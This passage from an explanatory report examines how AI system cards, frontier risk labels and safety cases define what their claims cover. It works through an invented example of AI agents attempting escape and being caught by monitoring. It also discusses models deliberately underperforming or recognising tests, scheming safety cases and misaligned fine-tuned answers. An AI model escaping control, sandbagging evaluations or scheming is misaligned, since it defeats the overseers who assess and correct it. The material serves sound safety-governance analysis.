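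0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 0.5% = 1.85%.

If the router sends only half of them there, the rate falls to 1.25%, although neither model has changed. These figures are invented. Scores for each model are still useful to API customers, who can choose a model directly.

Many later cards depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, refers readers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards for most of the safeguards. That saves repetition, but readers have to work out which older statements still hold for the new model. Anthropic took a similar shortcut within one release in June 2026, when it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but it would not work for refusals in biology or hacking, where the two products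 differ by design.

Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. By the end of the month, it had corrected the health scores because of a misconfigured test and added appendices on two other models and on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI also notes that the card's comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the scores published at launch. Anyone quoting a figure from a card should give the version's date and, for an older model, check the original card too.

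### The case of GPT-4.1

Some releases have no card. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in its API on April 14, 2025 without one, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, argued that the model did not introduce new ways of interacting and was not more intelligent than o3. OpenAI published some of the model's safety results on a new web page.

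The reason makes sense if a card exists to report new dangerous capabilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to add any. But it is a poor reason to omit the kind of card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, which is meant to help people decide whether a model suits their purpose. Those users need to know the model's limits even if the same company sells a more capable one. A model's tendencies can also get worse without any gain in its abilities. Soon after the launch, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at a substantially higher rate than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code.

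As a fair compromise, OpenAI could have published a shorter card that gave the results of its standard tests, identified the snapshot, and explained why it expected no new severe risk.

### What the law requires

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can use the code's Model Documentation Form to meet the AI Act's documentation duty for general-purpose models. The form covers the model's architecture, size, training process, data, compute and energy use, its intended uses, and the kinds of system that others may build it into. The unit of analysis is the model as supplied to others. The form also has a field for evidence of the model's identity, such as a cryptographic hash of the weights (a short code that changes if the file changes), which identifies the exact weights, or, for a hosted service, the endpoint's address, which does not.

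Providers do not have to publish this form, so it does not replace a public card. The AI Office and national authorities can request the information, and companies that build on the model get part of it.

Signatories with a model in the systemic-risk class also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally before they place the model on the market. In it they describe their evaluations and safeguards and justify releasing the model. The report is about the model too, but the provider has to list the versions it will offer or use, explain how their risks and safeguards differ, and supply the system prompt. This would suit a pair like Fable and Mythos. One report may cover several models only if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. The public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The title of Google's Argon report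 resembles the code's term, but that alone does not show that Google sends this document to the AI Office.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report at deployment. Every report must give the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The unit is again the model, at the point when outsiders first get access to it. A developer that builds a new agent on a model it has already reported probably needs no new report unless it has substantially modified the model, so OpenAI's appendix on dots may well have been voluntary.

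SB 53 lets developers include this information in a larger document, such as "a system card or model card". The law does not distinguish between the two names.

If OpenAI released GPT-4.1 today, it would have to provide documentation for the model in the EU, where that duty applies to general-purpose models whether or not they are at the frontier. Under California's SB 53, the requirement would depend on whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not published how many GPT-4.1 took. OpenAI has said that GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model, but it was comparing the model's abilities with those of its other models, while SB 53 uses the amount of training computation.

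## Do frontier risk labels describe the model, its safeguards or its deployment?

The most quoted line in a system card is often a label such as "High capability" or "ASL-3". These labels come from companies' safety frameworks, which set out which abilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework. Most of the labels describe what a model can do before anyone adds protections, but Anthropic's best-known label describes the protections themselves, and a few others depend on how the developer uses the model. The labels are therefore not grades on a single scale of danger, although they look like them.

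| Label | What it describes | What triggers it | What it requires | Can safeguards change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, Critical | Capability in one field | Tests and expert judgement, or failure to rule the level out | Safeguards before release and, at Critical, during development | No, but they affect the release decision |
| Anthropic: CB-1, CB-2 | Capability with chemical and biological weapons | Tests and expert judgement | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | No |
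| Anthropic: ASL-3 | A set of protections | Anthropic's decision to apply them | Keeping them in place | It consists of safeguards |
| Google: Critical Capability Level | Mostly capability without mitigations | Early-warning tests and further analysis | A safety case before most outside releases | No, but they affect the release decision |
| Meta (2025): High, Critical | Risk | Analysis of threat scenarios | No release at High, a halt to development at Critical | Yes |

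### How the meanings changed

OpenAI's labels originally described risk. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company graded each model low, medium, high or critical, once before mitigations and once after. It could release a model only if its grade after mitigations was medium or lower. In April 2025 it cut the levels to two, based them on capability and linked each to particular commitments. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical as one that could create unprecedented new pathways.

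Safeguards now affect the release decision instead of the label. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to estimate how likely severe harm is in deployment with its safeguards in place. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not sell a model graded "high" after mitigation, but it has since sold several models labelled High. The 2025 framework still seems to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

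Anthropic's 2023 policy used "AI Safety Level", or ASL, for both models and safeguards, and described ASL-3 systems as substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to "groups of technical and operational safeguards", so that it could match protections to specific capabilities instead of "broad model categories". Anthropic's February 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still uses ASLs for the protections on existing models, but no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid".

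Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds also commits the company to less than it once did. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping its models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments the company would not follow in practice.

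Google DeepMind's main definition has been more stable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as levels at which models or systems may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", and the September 2025 version used the same words. Google first assesses "inherent" risk, without mitigations, and compares the model with the CCLs. It then assesses "residual" risk, the risk that remains with mitigations in place, and bases the release decision on that.

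In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI, welcomes the earlier response but objects that Google does not explain how the two words differ. In biology, the tracked level and the Critical Capability Level (CCL) are otherwise almost the same. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the CCLs to give itself time to prepare. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the CCL, so a headline that a Gemini model has "reached a threshold" could refer to either level.

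Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave OpenAI's labels "high" and "critical" different meanings. A model was "high" risk if it gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, and Meta would not release it until mitigations reduced the risk to "moderate". A model was "critical" risk if it would uniquely enable such an outcome and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. A better safeguard or a narrower release could therefore change the label, as it could under OpenAI's 2023 rules.

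### Labels that depend on the developer

Some thresholds depend partly on how a model is used, so testing its weights alone cannot show whether it crosses them. Anthropic accurately heads its column of thresholds "Capability or usage threshold". One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge. The same model could cross it when working as an agent on Anthropic's own research but not when summarising recipes in an app.

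The levels for automated AI research depend even more on how the company uses the model. Google's "acceleration level 1" applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that progress is substantially faster than in the past, so a model that nobody has used cannot reach this level, however capable it is.

Anthropic's research threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). It is also met if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly in large part because of automation. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold combined gain. At double the pace, two years' progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

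In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant pace does not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A chip shortage could therefore keep Anthropic from meeting the condition even with the same models doing the same work. That rule suits a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it makes the label a poor description of the model.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

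On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. These protections are required once a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in earlier models. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not found that the model had crossed the threshold. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as people with only the internet. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

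The protections included classifiers aimed at a narrow set of weapons-related requests and stronger security for the weights. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect eight days before the launch no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but the "ASL-3" label would have stood for somewhat stronger protections in April than it did in late May.

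Applying the protections early was a sensible precaution, since a false alarm would probably just have blocked some requests. But the label by itself was weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic applied it because its tests no longer gave a clear answer. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 did have "CB-1" capability, its name for roughly the same threshold in chemistry and biology. The current policy calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in that case too, so the same level of protection can apply whether Anthropic has found the capability or is only unsure about it.

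Safeguards can also change a good deal while the capability label stays the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85% in August 2026. The company wanted to reduce false alarms, and it kept its blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology. If the blocks it removed had mostly stopped harmless questions, protection against weapons hardly changed.

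### ChatGPT agent and "High"

OpenAI took a similar precaution on July 17, 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run programs. It treated "this launch" as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of High, which was that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

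OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had described its preparations a month before the decision, as its models approached the biology threshold.

OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the High label for biology applied to the launch of ChatGPT agent, the product or the model inside it. If the browser and terminal made the difference, the same model might not have warranted the label without them. Three weeks later, OpenAI also treated a specific model, GPT-5's reasoning model, as High in biology. Labelling the model is safer when the concern is misuse, because someone who gets access to a capable model can often supply the tools. The tools included in each product matter more to a customer comparing two products.

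### GPT-6 Astra and "Critical"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6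 Sol on this test, and also found and used two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

OpenAI says the benchmark results reflect the access it gives vetted defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme, "not the default production configuration". The "Critical" label therefore describes what Astra can do with the right tools and permissions, and most customers do not get those permissions.

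In biology, OpenAI also tries to remove the effect of refusals from the label by counting each refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper estimate. This raised Astra's score on virology troubleshooting from 55.8% to 63.1%, above the expert benchmark of 31%. On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, it raised the score from 41.4% to 45.4%, still below the benchmark of 54%. Astra passed three of the four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution and may revise this after laboratory studies. Astra is below High in AI self-improvement and has no single overall label.

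OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, although they did not remove the model's Critical label. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI added classifiers, monitoring and limits on access.

The label had consequences before any customer used the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, prompted by the early evidence about Astra and by the Hugging Face incident. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical level. The company had to work out many of those responses that August,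 and conceded that it needed an approach beyond the framework.

### When labels are misread

Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity "risk threshold". OpenAI had judged the risk acceptable with its safeguards in place, but a reader could conclude from this wording that it had released a product it considered critically risky. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly called it a capability threshold and added that Astra needs the appropriate tools and access. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI's levels were levels of risk until 2025.

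ASL-3 had caused similar confusion. In May 2025 Axios reported that Anthropic had classified Opus 4 as Level 3 on a four-point scale, meaning that it posed "significantly higher risk". By then ASL-3 referred to a set of protections, and Anthropic had not established that the model needed them. Axios's reading would have been close to correct under the 2023 policy. Companies are partly responsible for such mistakes when they keep a term but change its meaning.

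### Why "High" and "ASL-3" do not fit on one scale

The term "ASL-3 protections" describes a set of safeguards, regardless of what a company applies them to. "High capability" describes the model itself and would still apply if somebody removed every safeguard. Because the two labels describe different things, it makes little sense to ask which is higher.

The capability thresholds behind the labels are easier to compare, at least in biology. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Google's level concerns attackers with low to medium resources and requires additional expected harm "at severe scale". But the companies measure added ability against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests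 a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

Some risks are covered by one company's framework but not another's, so a missing label may only mean that the company does not track that risk. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking, so Mythos 5.1 has no label to compare with Astra's "Critical", although it had the strongest hacking skills of any model Anthropic had released. Google has a level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025.

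Even within OpenAI, the response to a High rating depends on the risk area. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High in AI self-improvement needs only security controls. A model rated High in biology also needs safeguards against misuse before an outside release. One rated High in hacking probably needs protections against misaligned behaviour as well, if OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale.

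Common levels would help, and companies have begun to develop them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports an emerging consensus among the Forum's members on core thresholds for hacking. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks. The rating would describe weaknesses in safeguards rather than a model's ability.

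Google and Anthropic both already refer to a shared scale for the security of model weights, the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Both companies recommend roughly level 4 for models that can automate AI research. Google has adopted the goals of each level but not RAND's list of concrete measures, so two companies at "level 4" could still use different security measures.

Levels shared across companies are most realistic for concrete abilities, such as breaking into a fully updated browser without help. Companies would also have to agree on the tools, budget and number of attempts, or a model could get a lower level just because its developer tested it less thoroughly. A shared level for automated research would be much harder to define, since the existing thresholds refer to each company's own staff and rate of progress.

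Two other approaches don't require shared labels. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets companies' tests and framework classifications side by side, so readers can see where a classification is missing. Anthropic would ultimately like third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. The same reviewer could then compare companies that use different labels, though reviewers would need more access than most have now.

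### Capability or remaining risk?

Developers have good reasons to label a model's capability. The label determines which safeguards the model needs, so developers have to assign it first. Google adds that anyone who obtains or alters the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The EU also ignores mitigations when it puts a model in the systemic-risk class.

Capability is also easier to measure than risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered limiting risk directly, with rules that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They thought such rules were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They recommended that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

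But a capability label doesn't show how often harmful attempts succeed, which is what most people outside the company want to know. The hypothetical product that blocked 95% of harmful attempts had 20 successes a year. If a rival sold an equally capable model to similar users but blocked only half of attempts, it would have 200, yet both models would have the same label. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is meant to address this, but it includes no number that outsiders could check.

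Anthropic has gone furthest towards rating the risk left after mitigations, which its regular risk reports must assess for each threat. The misalignment case in its August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. One concerns the models' abilities (they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities), several concern their tendencies, and others concern whether the company's protections would prevent a catastrophe.

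Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. Those disclosures would not have changed a label based only on capability.

Ratings of remaining risk, however, leave more to a company's judgement and may depend on its competitors. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it can take into account that another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. This is a fair point about marginal risk, since Google's release then adds less danger, but it means that Google's rating could improve because a rival released a less safe model. Anthropic may also use marginal arguments, but it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

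## How can a risk claim state what it covers?

A label such as "High" is too short to include the conditions under which it holds. Safety engineers use a longer form, the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a particular thing is acceptable in a particular setting. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries use safety cases, and interest in using them for advanced AI has grown since 2024.

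### Fixing the boundary first

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the work into six steps. The developer

1. defines the "macrosystem" and the deployment decision;
2. lists the unacceptable outcomes, such as the weights leaving the company's servers;
3. justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights;
4. divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one agent and the classifier that monitors it;
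5. estimates the risk from each subsystem acting alone;
6. estimates the risk from subsystems acting together.

A risk claim can specify a macrosystem, a deployment setting and a fixed period. A macrosystem includes AI models, other software and people. One example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. The setting follows from the deployment decision, which might be to give 1,000 beta testers access through a chat window. The period is called the "deployment window", and extending it requires a new assessment. The claim might then be that this macrosystem, in this setting and during this window, has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

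Some invented numbers show why the people and procedures belong inside the boundary. Suppose some of a company's agents try to escape. Each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 49% chance of getting caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the company shuts down all its agents the first time it catches one, the chance that an escape comes first is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.49) = 2%.

If the company instead carries on after each catch and there are 100 attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agents are the same in both cases. (Both calculations treat attempts as independent, but Clymer and colleagues warn that agents could learn from attempts that nobody notices.)

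The unit also depends on the kind of argument. In an inability argument, the developer argues that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers, which is close to a claim about the weights. A control argument relies on monitoring and restrictions, so it covers the system and the people running it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the AI could do serious harm but argues that it won't, which is a claim about propensity. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. If a developer publishes the weights, an inability argument may still hold, but a control argument no longer does.

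Much of the later work builds on this paper and on *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* uses both to define "safety case". The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and worked with GovAI on a safety case template for hacking risks, described in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The template doesn't specify the deployment, but a real case would have to say whether the release is staged or global, and whether users get an API or the weights. A case for published weights needs more foresight, because the developer cannot take the model offline if the argument fails.

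A company that builds on someone else's model has to draw the boundary elsewhere. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of RobotCorp, a firm that uses a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp assures its own configured copy of the agent and puts the agent as supplied in the "environment", meaning the things it relies on in its argument but does not try to prove. This is honest, and readers can see which questions they would need to ask Google.

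*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) takes much the same view as Narayanan and Kapoor, that safety depends on the surrounding system and its context. An inability argument partly avoids this dependence by assuming the worst realistic setting.

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming was vague about what it covered. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that the meaning of "AI model" was unclear and that "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

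### What test reports have to name

A safety case is only as specific as the tests behind it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere in developing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. Three criteria require a report to give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to bring out the model's best performance. Others require it to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what would prove its conclusions wrong. Developers can keep hazardous details out of the public report if they show those details to an independent body that vouches for them. STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so the report of a poor test can still score well.

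*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and conditions that would falsify the conclusions. The reports met a smaller share of the criteria for individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, while the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

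All three reports came out before STREAM, and their developers were among the most open at the time, so the results are weak evidence about later reports or less open companies. Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM.

One of their examples shows how a missing detail can hide a change in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which each question has one correct answer. The test's creators recommend a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

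Independent evaluators have also worked on their own standard. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the launch of a network of evaluation organisations and "a new standard for independent evaluations". The speakers came from groups including METR, RAND and SecureBio, and one of them, Samira Nedungadi, also co-wrote STREAM.

Newer guidance covers more subjects in less detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring in advance, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. If they keep adjusting the prompts, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, the stage at which most overclaiming happens. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information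 should AI evaluators share?* fills part of this gap by recommending that evaluators state the contexts to which their results apply.

The largest audit so far suggests that few published results come with enough detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
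- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.
- Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same thing, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders. The audit draws on shared databases, so some of the missing settings may appear in the original reports. Most of the benchmarks also measure general ability rather than danger.

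Reuel and colleagues turned the audit into a public website that updates as new results arrive. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to disclose details including the reasoning budget, the harness and its version, and how the harness handles long contexts. Differences in those settings accounted for much of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### A short form for a scoped claim

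A full safety case can run to dozens of pages, but its scope fits into two sentences:

> As of [date], [snapshot] does not cause [defined harm] when it is run with [prompt, scaffold, tools and budget] and [safeguards], and [these users] have [this access]. The claim holds until [date] or until [these changes].

The changes that end a risk claim have to be ones that somebody would notice, such as a new model snapshot or a new tool. Such a change doesn't show that the claim was wrong. If a company loosens its filters in March, a claim that assumed the old filters no longer applies, but it may have been true in February. A jailbreak that already worked in February would show that the claim had been false all along.

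### One claim about cyberattacks, rewritten

The claim "The model does not provide meaningful help with cyberattacks" is too vague to test because it leaves out the attacker, the method and the target. Goemans and colleagues make such claims testable by specifying all three. In their main example, meaningful help would raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.

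The table applies the short form to an invented model, Alder, as of December 1, 2026. All three versions concern the November 20 snapshot.

| | Weights | Chat app | Coding agent for 40 banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Does not raise a non-expert to apprentice level | The same, even if the user spends 40 hours trying to get past the safeguards | Does not carry out a substantial part of any break-in at another organisation |
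| Configuration | Fine-tuned for hacking, with the best scaffold and tools the testers can build | The app's own prompt, tools and limits | The vendor's scaffold, with access to each bank's own code |
| Safeguards assumed | None | Trained refusals, filters and account bans | The same, plus no internet access and a review of logs |
| Users and access | Anyone with the file | Anyone with an account | 2,000 vetted programmers |
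| Valid until | June 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
| Ends early if | A new scaffold or training method clearly improves similar models at hacking | The company changes the snapshot, tools or safeguards | The same, or a bank connects the agent to the internet |

For the weights, the main evidence would be capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system. Testers also need to know how people do without the model. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 35%. If non-experts using Alder solve 14%, the result supports the claim. Alder must also score below 35% when it works alone as an agent, since a non-expert could leave the job to it. The company must then show that the exercises predict success in real attacks and that Alder was not deliberately underperforming. Ruling out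 deliberate underperformance has become harder because models now more often recognise when they are being tested, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Fine-tuning the file and getting non-experts to 35% would refute the claim about the weights, even if no attack ever happens. A jailbreak that only makes Alder answer forbidden questions would not refute it, because the claim already assumes the refusals are gone.

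If Alder failed this test, the company could still make the claim about the chat app. To support it, the company would need skilled testers to attack the app exactly as customers get it and record how long each successful attack took. A single repeatable jailbreak that was found within 40 hours and gave apprentice-level help would refute the claim. The UK institute's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so 40 hours is a demanding standard. Success with a stolen and fine-tuned copy of the weights would not affect the claim about the app.

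The claim about the banks is a forecast of events, and one confirmed break-in would refute it. Most of the evidence concerns the deployment, including identity checks, tests of the network restrictions, and logs. Even if reviewers check 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be about 50 attacks in the 500,000 sessions over the three months. This calculation assumes that the reviewers would recognise any attack in the sessions they checked.

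### What scoping costs

A company can make a claim so narrow that it is certainly true but useless. The claim "On November 20, Alder failed these 40 exercises at the first attempt without tools" will always be true, but no attacker has to work under those conditions. A good check is to ask which decision the claim would change. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its French counterpart advises evaluators with limited resources to establish this first.

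Narrow claims can also leave gaps between companies. With the hospital's triage chatbot, this could happen if Google assures only the model and RobotCorp assures only its own configuration.

Fast releases are a bigger practical problem. Six people spent about four person-months over three months on a single round of review of DeepMind's safety case, with little input from the company. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months, so a three-month review would have finished after the model had been replaced. A claim about hacking can also go out of date while the model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum recommends regularly updating threat models as attackers find new methods and the balance between attack and defence shifts.

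One way to make an assessment cover several snapshots is to leave a margin below the dangerous level. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google takes a model being below an alert threshold as evidence that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers of the scheming case object that developers are trying to improve some of the underlying abilities, such as situational awareness, because those abilities make products more useful. They want each case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

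Continuous assessment goes further by requiring the company to keep showing that its claim holds. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and revoke the certificate if it doesn't. In their template, Goemans and colleagues call for monitoring of the model's use and of new kinds of attack, a written procedure for revising the case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. The EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's regular risk reports apply parts of this approach.

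Goemans and colleagues also list ways this could fail. Harm may happen faster than anyone can notice and respond, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down a product that is selling well. An outside auditor with the power to revoke approval would help with the commercial pressure but not with the speed of harm. Once weights are published, neither monitoring nor revoking approval helps much, so the margin before release has to be much larger to allow for tools and training methods not yet invented.
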